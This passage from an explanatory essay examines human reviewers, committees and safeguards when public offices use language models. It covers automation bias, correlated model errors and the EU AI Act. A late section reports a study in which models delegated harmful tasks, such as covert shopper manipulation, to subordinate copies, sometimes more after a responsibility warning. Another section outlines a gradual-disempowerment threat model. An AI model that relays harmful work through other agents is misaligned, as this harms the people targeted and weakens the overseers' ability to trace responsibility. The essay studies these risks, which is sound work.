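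Participants who gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one consulted the model less and answered more questions correctly. When the screen reminded them of the payments before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. People without AI declined 41 per cent of the time under the same payments. A reviewer who signs a bad refusal could lose more than these participants could, but nobody has tested whether a threat to her reputation would work better.

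An adviser that is nearly always wrong is even less like a deployed system than Shaw and Nave's chatbot. The design is meant to rule out the possibility that people follow the advice as a sensible way to save effort. But participants did not know how bad the advice was, and they received no feedback that would have shown them. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether admissions of ignorance would fall as much if the advice were usually correct. In an office it often would be, and a reviewer who admitted ignorance less often might then be right to do so.

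They also contrast their results with older research on advice, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. This contrast is some reason to think that people defer unusually readily to AI. However, the older research mostly concerns people who already hold an opinion, and few people already have an opinion about the turtle. There was also no group of participants who heard the same wrong answers from a person, for comparison.

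### Doctors and police officers

People solving puzzles for small payments may be less careful than professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who saw the original recommendations.

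The doctors could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent in both groups did. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes a case, close to the benefits reviewer's fifteen minutes a file, so extreme haste is not a good explanation. The training did not make them immune to flawed advice, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so its results don't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

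Doctors can also fail to use a model's correct answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 American doctors access to a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists.

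These are real but inexact counterparts to the nine good recommendations that the benefits reviewer overturned. The doctors in the 2024 trial chose what to ask the model, so some may never have seen its best answer. Written cases also suit a language model, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. Even so, an office cannot assume that a person and a model together will do better than the model alone.

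It is unclear how much expertise helps reviewers catch a machine's errors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. In four of them, experts followed the advice less often than novices did, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Among the radiologists reading mammograms, the most experienced resisted wrong suggestions much better than the beginners, but even their accuracy fell by almost half.

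Professionals' own opinions can also affect which advice they accept. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgment. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers would be better at catching mistakes that surprise them than mistakes that fit their prejudices. If a benefits reviewer already suspects that people exaggerate back pain, a wrongful refusal of the warehouse worker's claim will look sensible to her before she reads the reasons.

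### The same advice from a person

Experiments that compare AI advice with no advice can show that people defer, but not that they defer more to AI than to a human adviser. The nuclear-crisis experiment and the studies of films, puzzles and written explanations all have this weakness. Researchers can make the comparison by giving people identical advice and changing only the name of its source.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 265 doctors to diagnose eight chest X-rays each, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Of the doctors, 138 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

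Wrong advice made radiologists and other doctors much less accurate, and labelling the advice as coming from AI had no significant effect on their diagnoses. About 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other doctors got both of the cases with bad advice wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at resisting it. So an office that surveys its reviewers and finds them sceptical of the software still knows little about whether they will approve bad advice.

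Kahn and colleagues got a similar result with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They showed the cadets pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They switched 6.5 per cent of the time with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. In a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent.

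The cadets paid more attention to testing. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, had supposedly been extensively tested and trained as when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that military education can produce well-judged trust. But the cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they may have switched less because they were better at the task.

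Labels have mattered more in some other studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors rated advice more highly when they thought it came from AI, the opposite of how the radiologists reacted in 2021. All the advice was correct, so the experiment did not test whether doctors would catch errors. The label also mattered in the conversations about exercise, but the doctors and cadets received a single recommendation and could not question it.

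Studies that change only the label on a piece of advice miss what a language model might do differently, because the words stay the same. The aircraft recommendations contained no argument, and the X-ray advice came from human experts. A real model may give more reasons than a human colleague, or better-worded ones. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varied the style of financial advice as well as the label and found that style mattered more. People rated the expert's advice better than the AI's on eight of ten measures, including how misleading it seemed and how much they intended to rely on it. These ratings may not predict behavior, though, since the radiologists' ratings were a poor guide to what they did.

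A better comparison would plant errors, as in the benefits office's test, in recommendations that officials and a language model had each written in their own way. If reviewers missed as many of the officials' errors as the model's, the office would have had the same problem with its clever officials for years. None of these experiments included that comparison, and none used judges or benefits officials as reviewers.

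## Does a committee still help when its members consult the same model?

An office that doubts whether one reviewer will catch a model's errors can give the file to a committee. Committees pool knowledge. On a panel of five hearing the warehouse worker's claim, one member may understand back injuries and another warehouse work. Committees also represent different interests, so the panel might include people from a trade union and the finance department. And they make it hard for one person to act alone, because an official with a grudge against the worker has to persuade two colleagues to refuse her claim.

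A shared language model can weaken all of this. If everyone has already asked it about the doctor's letter, the member who understands back injuries may see no need to speak. The union member may argue from the model's account of the case instead of what claimants have told her. Anyone who can change the model's instructions can influence all five members without persuading any of them in person.

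The loss of pooled knowledge is the easiest to quantify, because committee members pool knowledge to find a correct answer, whereas a dispute between the union and the finance department may not have one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose each of the five is right about 70 per cent of claims and their mistakes are independent, so that one member's mistake on a file makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right whenever three, four or five members are right, which has probability

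10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

(The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which members are right.) So the committee is right 83.7 per cent of the time. With 25 such members it would be right about 98 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 per cent as the committee grows. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single member when each member is wrong more often than right. If each were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five would be right less than 32 per cent of the time.

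The size of the majority also indicates how likely a decision is to be wrong. In 1,000 claims, the five members would make 163 wrong decisions, of which 132 would come from votes of three to two and only two or three would be unanimous. An office that sent every three-to-two decision to a senior colleague would have to refer 441 claims, but these would include most of the committee's mistakes.

### Members who make the same mistakes

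In real committees, members' mistakes are rarely independent. Five officials who trained under the same manager and read the same vague letter are likely to make mistakes on the same files. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the members' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

Averaging *n* independent judgments divides their variance, a measure of random error, by *n*. If every pair of judgments has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The committee therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent members:

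effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Five members with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent members. Adding more members with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 2.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that this number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right, because that also depends on the pattern of shared errors. In one pattern, the five members always cast the same vote on half the files, because something in the file sways them all the same way, and judge independently on the other half. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the majority is right about 77 per cent of the time, roughly halfway between the accuracy of one member and that of five independent members.

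### Groupthink and its critics

Committee members can also lead one another into the same mistake. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may come to care more about agreeing than about judging the options realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence as agreement and pressure anyone who dissents.

Janis's best-known case is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing of Cuban exiles in April 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, wrote memos against the plan but said little in the meetings, and later blamed himself for keeping quiet. Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own opinions at first, ask members to criticise proposals and bring in outsiders. He thought Kennedy's advisers did much better in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the president stayed away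 from some of their meetings so that they would speak freely.

Critics have questioned both the history and the psychology behind Janis's theory of groupthink. Roderick Kramer, in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), used newly available records to argue that political calculation explained Kennedy's decision better than a wish for harmony did. Robert Baron, in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), found weak experimental support for the idea that groupthink requires a close-knit group. But he thought symptoms such as self-censorship were common in ordinary groups, which would make the problem more widespread than Janis supposed.

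When Kennedy's advisers considered the Bay of Pigs invasion, they relied heavily on the CIA, which had designed the plan, to tell them how likely it was to work. Committee members who depend on one source can all make the same mistake, even if nobody feels pressure to agree.

### Five members and one model

Suppose all five members of the benefits panel consult the same language model, which judges 90 per cent of claims correctly, and always follow its advice.

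| How the five members decide 1,000 claims | Right | Wrong | Wrong by three votes to two | Wrong and unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own independent judgment, each right 70% of the time | 837 | 163 | 132 | 2 |
| All follow one model that is right 90% of the time | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each follows a different, independent adviser that is right 90% of the time | 991 | 9 | 8 | fewer than 1 |

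Using the shared model spares 63 claimants a wrong decision, which is a good reason to use it, even for an office that values independent thinking. But the votes no longer show which decisions to check, because the committee is as united on the 100 wrong decisions as on the 900 right ones. Independent advisers of the same quality would have prevented nearly all of the mistakes.

People don't follow a model every time, but a majority vote can make a committee follow it more often than a single member would. If reviewers deferred as often as participants without a bonus or feedback did in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a single reviewer would catch 20 of the model's 100 errors. A committee of five would catch about six, because three members have to reject the same wrong answer. It would also overturn far fewer of the model's correct answers, so it would get 893 claims right, compared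 with 812 for the single reviewer. The model alone would do slightly better than the committee.

Five reviewers who performed like the people given a bonus and feedback would get 931 claims right, more than the model alone or any one of them working with it. A committee can therefore improve on a shared model if its members are reasonably good at rejecting bad advice. But the calculation assumes that members accept wrong answers independently, and all five may well accept the same wrong answer if the model gives a page of convincing reasons for it.

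### Would a different company's model help?

Giving each member a model from a different company helps only if the models make different mistakes, and researchers have found that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models agree because both are right.

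Newer models fit the pattern. Hossain and his co-authors asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models averaged 92 per cent accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent for three independent judges of the same accuracy.

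Unanimity among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent voters. They all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent voters of similar accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent of their unanimous answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, so a committee shouldn't assume that models' answers are more independent when they come with reasoning.

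Kohli also estimated that panels of people keep about twice as much independence as the models did. This comparison probably overstates people's independence, because the test treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counted as the right answer.

Adding weaker models can increase independence, because strong and weak models tend to fail on different questions. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three-company panel's, even though that panel had only 1.4 effective judges. On a second set of questions, about which answers were safer, the mixed panel did better, at 71 per cent compared with 68. Diversity can make up for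 some loss of accuracy, but an office would have to test whether it does on its own files.

Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-written labels for online shopping, used 21 judges built from various models and prompts. The judges amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still beat every member. In Kohli's study, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better, but an office can identify that model only if it already knows many of the right answers.

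A model may also be biased when it checks another model's recommendation. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. If a benefits office's second model misreads "substantially" in the same way as the first, it will approve the refusal.

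### Committees that talk before they vote

Condorcet's calculation leaves out discussion, in which members can correct one another. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested whether models can do the same. They put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three and had them exchange short messages until they agreed. The groups estimated the number of disks in a jar, assessed scientific papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent and forecast football matches.

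On all four tasks, the answer a group agreed on was more accurate on average than the average of its members' first answers. In the sabotage task, discussion improved the result in 19 of the 25 cases where the agent was engaged in sabotage. But when the group was three copies of the same model, discussion did not detectably improve accuracy on the two tasks tested, the jars and the papers. The copies did not always start with the same answer, so five committee members who consult the same model could bring somewhat different answers and still gain nothing by discussing them.

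A single model sometimes did better than the mixed group, but which model did so depended on the task. Google's did better on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's on the papers. A mixed group therefore helps protect an office that does not know which model suits its work from relying on a poor choice. All of these models were small, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues say it is unknown whether stronger ones would gain as much.

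People seem to benefit from seeing AI advisers disagree, up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received predictions from panels of three or five AIs on questions such as whether somebody would reoffend. Their accuracy improved on every task when four of the five AIs agreed, but did not improve significantly when the AIs split three to two. Such a split may still be useful to an office that can refer the case to somebody else, but its members will not see one if they all consult the same model.

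A model can also help a committee without recommending an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. For every candidate, each member knew four facts that the others also knew and two that the others did not. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, and the group could reliably find the best one only by combining what its members knew. Groups in such experiments tend to spend their time on facts that everyone already has.

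In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged this would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, or argued for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 57 per cent of these groups, compared with 33 per cent of the groups without GPT-5. When the model addressed the whole group, members also revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, instead of 1.7.

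Some of the improvement may reflect only more agreement, since a group counted as right only if it was unanimous, and the groups with the model were much more likely to agree unanimously on an answer, right or wrong. Córdova and colleagues also compared these groups with groups that had no facilitator, so a good human chair might have done as well. Even so, the model helped the members use their own knowledge, the opposite of what happens when all five members of a panel adopt its answer. An office could use the same software in either way.

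### Many institutions, one model

Separate institutions can also make up for one another's mistakes, even without communicating. A claimant whom one agency misjudges may get a fairer decision from another, and an employer may hire somebody a competitor overlooked. Researchers call many institutions' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease.

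The formal argument starts with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment or buy a more accurate ranking that its competitor can buy too.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own judgment puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Using a standard formula for random errors in rankings, which Kleinberg and Raghavan also consider, the firms can expect these results:

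| Choice | Average value of the firm's hire | Average value of its competitor's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgment | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only this firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but once both have adopted it they hire slightly worse people than before. The firm that hires second then has to take the next name on the same list. If the firms judged separately, it would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might notice a good one whom the first firm ranked last.

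The loss in this example is tiny, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger is smaller than many people think. (Manish Raghavan co-wrote both papers.) They point out that human recruiters also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents. A single system could also combine the scores of many algorithms. In their simulations, this did better than leaving each firm with its own algorithm, although they are unsure whether it is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies.

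People also worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same applicants out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 different models in use, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen at random, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up unemployed whichever system employers use. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with a fixed number of jobs, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

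This reply is weaker for benefits, because the number of awards isn't fixed. Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of people who are entitled to help. All three would refuse one entitled person in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but could refuse as many as one in ten if they followed the same model. (Separate judgments would also give people who don't qualify three chances to benefit from a mistake.) An appeal is also more likely to repeat a wrongful refusal if the tribunal consults the model that wrote it.

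Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that institutions sharing one algorithm may stop learning. If a promising kind of candidate does badly by chance in the first few cases, the algorithm stops recommending such people and never gathers the evidence that would correct it. Separate systems are less likely to have the same bad luck. In the simulations, societies with several independent algorithms identified the better of two options more often than those with one. If every benefits office refused people with irregular shifts, nobody would find out how such claimants would have managed with support.

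These results come mostly from theory and simulations of hiring. They show what happens if institutions share a model, but not how many do. Research on correlated errors suggests that counting the institutions that share a supplier would understate the problem, because two agencies with different suppliers may still refuse many of the same people.

### A national rule is uniform too

The sixteen-hour limit already makes every benefits office in the country give the same answer to the same claim, and if the limit is badly chosen, a panel that has to apply it can't overrule it. Uniformity also has advantages. For example, it let the Australian court reject income averaging for everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan argue that shared algorithms may also make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes come from one ranking.

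But nobody mistakes five clerks who apply the sixteen-hour limit for five opinions that sixteen is the right number. When five panel members each recommend refusal and give reasons, the chair will naturally count five opinions. If they all consulted the same model beforehand, she has heard one opinion five times in different words. In the false alarm of 1979, officers whose screens all agreed could still check with the radar sites. The chair has no such check unless somebody on the panel has spoken to the claimant or her doctor.

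With a rule, critics also have to find their own arguments. A union member who thinks sixteen hours is unfair to warehouse staff has to draw on what she knows about warehouses, and her colleagues have to answer from what they know. If she asks the model for the best objection to a refusal, and a colleague asks it for the best reply, the two can have a lively debate in which both overlook the same sentence in the doctor's letter. Their disagreement would make the panel's review look thorough.

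Committees had a similar problem before language models. Many work from a single paper by a secretary or senior official, who chooses the arguments as well as the facts, much as the flood officials did for their minister. But the members know they have all read the same paper, and they usually have to look elsewhere for objections to it. A language model can write the paper and then answer each member's questions about it in private. Giving the panel a week instead of an hour would not restore its independence if the members spent the week asking the same model. A panel that relied on one tireless secretary for everything would be in much the same position.

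None of the experiments described here gave every member of a human committee the same model's answer, so the size of the effect is unknown. An office could measure it with a batch of files whose correct answers it already knows. The members would vote in secret before consulting the model and again afterwards. If the correlation between their errors rose from 0.2 to 0.8, a committee of five would go from being equivalent to 2.8 independent members to being equivalent to 1.2.

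## Which safeguards built for procedures and committees still work?

A benefits office that adopts a language model will usually keep the safeguards it already has. Lawyers examine the system before the office uses it, decisions come with reasons and an official's signature, claimants can appeal, a named manager answers for the results, and the minister can end the arrangement. Organisations developed these safeguards for clerks, forms and committees, and some safeguards rely on features that a language model lacks.

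### Reading the rule before adopting it

Government lawyers could object to Robodebt's income averaging in 2014 because somebody had described the method in writing. An office that adopts a language model can read its own instructions to the model and the supplier's documentation, but it cannot learn from any text whether the model will reject an application from a warehouse worker with irregular shifts. In this respect, using a model differs in kind from using a coded rule and is closer to hiring an official. Employers cannot be sure how a new official will decide cases either, so they use references and probation.

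The equivalent of probation for a model is a trial on files whose correct answers the office already knows. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 files chosen at random, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate would make no mistakes on 300 files only about 5 per cent of the time. Extra time helps because the office can test more files. But a random sample may contain nothing like Balchen's Antarctic case, and the office would have to repeat the trial whenever the supplier changed the model.

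An office can also write down some limits in advance. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that officials who review a system's results often see only the effects of designers' earlier choices, such as how to weigh cost against fairness. Santoro wants public bodies to decide beforehand what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it must pass a case to a person and what should trigger a shutdown. Before winning a contract, suppliers would have to show that their product stays within these limits. Lawyers can read such limits much as they read a rule. For example, "no refusal until an official has telephoned the claimant" protects the warehouse worker however the model interprets "substantially", provided that staff or ordinary software enforce it.

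### Written reasons

Written reasons are supposed to show how an official reached a decision. The loan experiment showed that a model's reasons are a poor account of how it reached its decision, and a longer deadline would not make them more faithful.

But giving reasons also commits the office to a position that others can check, and this safeguard still works when an AI makes the decision. If the refusal letter gives the worker's average as 20 hours a week and her payslips show 12, a tribunal can overturn the refusal without knowing what happened inside the model. Slowing down helps with this kind of check, because every factual claim takes time to verify. It does not help to uncover an influence that the letter leaves out, which requires a test like the loan experiment.

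### Human sign-off

Many governments permit algorithms only if a person oversees each decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents of this kind, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Green's first criticism is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require.

The second criticism is that oversight rules can make bad systems look legitimate. Suppose an agency wants to buy a tool that makes many mistakes, and it answers critics by saying that an official will make every final decision. This greatly weakens their objection, even though the official will miss many of the mistakes, and the agency and the supplier can blame her when those mistakes come to light. The public may then be worse off than with no oversight rule, if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the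 tool. But the agency might well have bought it anyway. The Australian government, for example, launched Robodebt without having an official check each debt.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual decision to the institution. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. For a language model, the evidence could come from planting errors in its output and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

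Green was writing mainly about older tools, such as risk scores for criminal defendants, so the weakness of human sign-off is not new. In their puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave found that slowing down does not reliably fix it.

The best-known oversight duty, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duty would probably cover a model that assesses benefit claims in an EU country, because the European Commission's *AI Act* guide lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk. But if a public authority's system is already in service when the duty begins, the authority has until August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changes the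 design first.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. The delay happened partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would follow to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly bought time.

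*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Suppliers must also enable the people overseeing these systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

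Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it puts the duty to address that bias on the supplier, which is the wrong party or at least only one of the right ones. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the office controls the reviewer's workload, training and incentives, which also affect how readily she defers to the AI. A supplier may decide that a warning notice is enough. Enforcement will also be hard, because proving that a reviewer deferred too much usually requires knowing the right answer. A supplier that tries to make reviewers more suspicious could also lead them to overturn more correct recommendations.

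### Appeal

An appeal can correct a decision even if every earlier check has failed. When the Australian court rejected income averaging in *Amato*, its ruling undermined every debt that relied on the same method. But if the warehouse worker persuades a tribunal that a model misread her doctor's letter, the ruling corrects her case and perhaps nobody else's, because she has no rule to challenge and the model's next misreading may look quite different. Someone who appeals against one official's poor judgment is in a similar position.

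However, the office could make her appeal more useful than an appeal against an official. It could correct its guidance, rerun the model on old files with similar letters, and send any changed decisions to staff. Asking several hundred officials to reconsider their old cases would cost far more. To rerun the model, the office would have to keep the old files and the version of the model that decided them, and it would have to want to find its mistakes. The department behind Robodebt, by contrast, settled individual cases and continued the scheme.

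### A named person who answers for the result

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a writer on finance and management, calls an arrangement like that one an accountability sink, meaning a structure that absorbs the blame for a decision so that nobody has to answer for it. *Accountability sinks*, Working Library's note on the book, gives the example of a hotel company executive who cuts the cleaning staff. A guest later arrives and her room is not ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room, and she cannot reach the executive. A sink stops the complaints of the people affected from changing how the organisation behaves. Davies's rule is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

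Davies, in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, says that managers create some sinks deliberately to protect themselves, while others arise because organisations make decisions on an industrial scale. Handling fewer cases might remove the second kind, since the hotel clerk could then telephone the executive, but it would not remove a sink that the executive wanted.

People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator when an automated system that the operator barely controlled fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, and the nearest human takes the blame. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009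 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying manually at that altitude.

The same office can have both problems. The claimant cannot reach the manager who chose the language model, and the reviewer who had fifteen minutes for the file gets the blame. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) draw attention to the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, who are usually overlooked. After a failure, investigators tend to blame either the design or the user, but these integrators may have determined what the user saw and how much of it she understood.

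Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that whether AI makes responsibility disappear depends on how people design the system and the institution around it. A government can keep each decision traceable to a responsible person and make sure staff can check whether the software works. They also argue that accountability requires someone who responds to penalties. A model has no salary or reputation to lose, so a person must be named as responsible.

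The person responsible for a decision need not control every step. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18s from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer is more reliable than the pilots during the launch, but they remain responsible for the aircraft. This seems fair partly because the Navy has tested the computer at one narrow task and trained the pilots to monitor it. It is much less fair to hold a benefits reviewer responsible if her office has neither tested its model nor trained her to monitor it. Giving her more time makes it fairer to blame her for mistakes she could have found, but not for others. It makes more sense to name the manager who chose the model and can withdraw it as the person responsible.

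### When models delegate to other models

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when a model passes part of its work to another model. In *Delegated Misalignment* (September 2026), Ying, Yan and colleagues gave six models 49 harmful tasks, such as designing a covert system to manipulate shoppers. Each model first received the tasks directly. In a second set-up, it acted as a principal that could refuse a task or pass instructions to a subordinate, another copy of the same model that saw only those instructions. The principal was also under pressure to get the job done.

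Ying and colleagues then warned two of the principals that a log would trace everything the subordinate did back to them, and that they would be responsible for any violations. The warning cut the share of tasks in which DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on harmful instructions from 65 per cent to 6 per cent. GPT-5 had little room to improve, having passed them on in only 2 per cent of tasks before the warning, but its subordinate completed more of the harmful tasks afterwards.

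| Harmful tasks completed in full, out of 49 | Model alone | Through a subordinate | Through a subordinate, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 | not tested |

Ying and colleagues suggest that the warning led GPT-5 to write cleaner-looking instructions, which the subordinate accepted more readily. They did not test this explanation directly, and with only 49 tasks, chance could account for much of the increase from 18 to 26. Claude's results also show that delegation does not always make outcomes worse, since a second model can act as a filter.

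The warning was only text, with no penalty behind it. It made one model far more cautious and failed to help another, much like the bans on cheating in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. An office therefore cannot assume that telling a model it is responsible will affect it as it might affect an official. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that every delegate in a chain should answer for the work it passes on, as a building contractor answers for subcontractors. An investigator would then know where to look, but the chain still has to end with somebody who can pay damages or lose a job.

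### Taking the decision back

An office can take a decision back by reversing a particular result or by removing the delegate. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter limits on actions that nobody can undo. They also suggest permissions that expire when a task ends, and an automatic cut-off if a system starts behaving suspiciously. A benefits office might let the model draft any letter but not stop a payment. A week's delay before a payment stops also helps a great deal, because it gives the claimant time to object.

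Removing the delegate may be harder. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions without a sudden AI takeover. In their account, economies and states serve people's interests partly because of votes and laws, but also because they need people to work, buy things, pay taxes and carry out orders. For example, a government that depends on its clerks and soldiers has to keep most of them willing to co-operate.

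AI reduces this dependence each time it takes over a job. Organisations that refuse to use AI may lose out to those that use it, so each has a reason to adopt it even if the combined result is bad for nearly everyone. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable laws, while workers with less economic power find it harder to resist. People might keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, including the right to vote and to give orders, but lose real authority as those votes and orders affected less and less.

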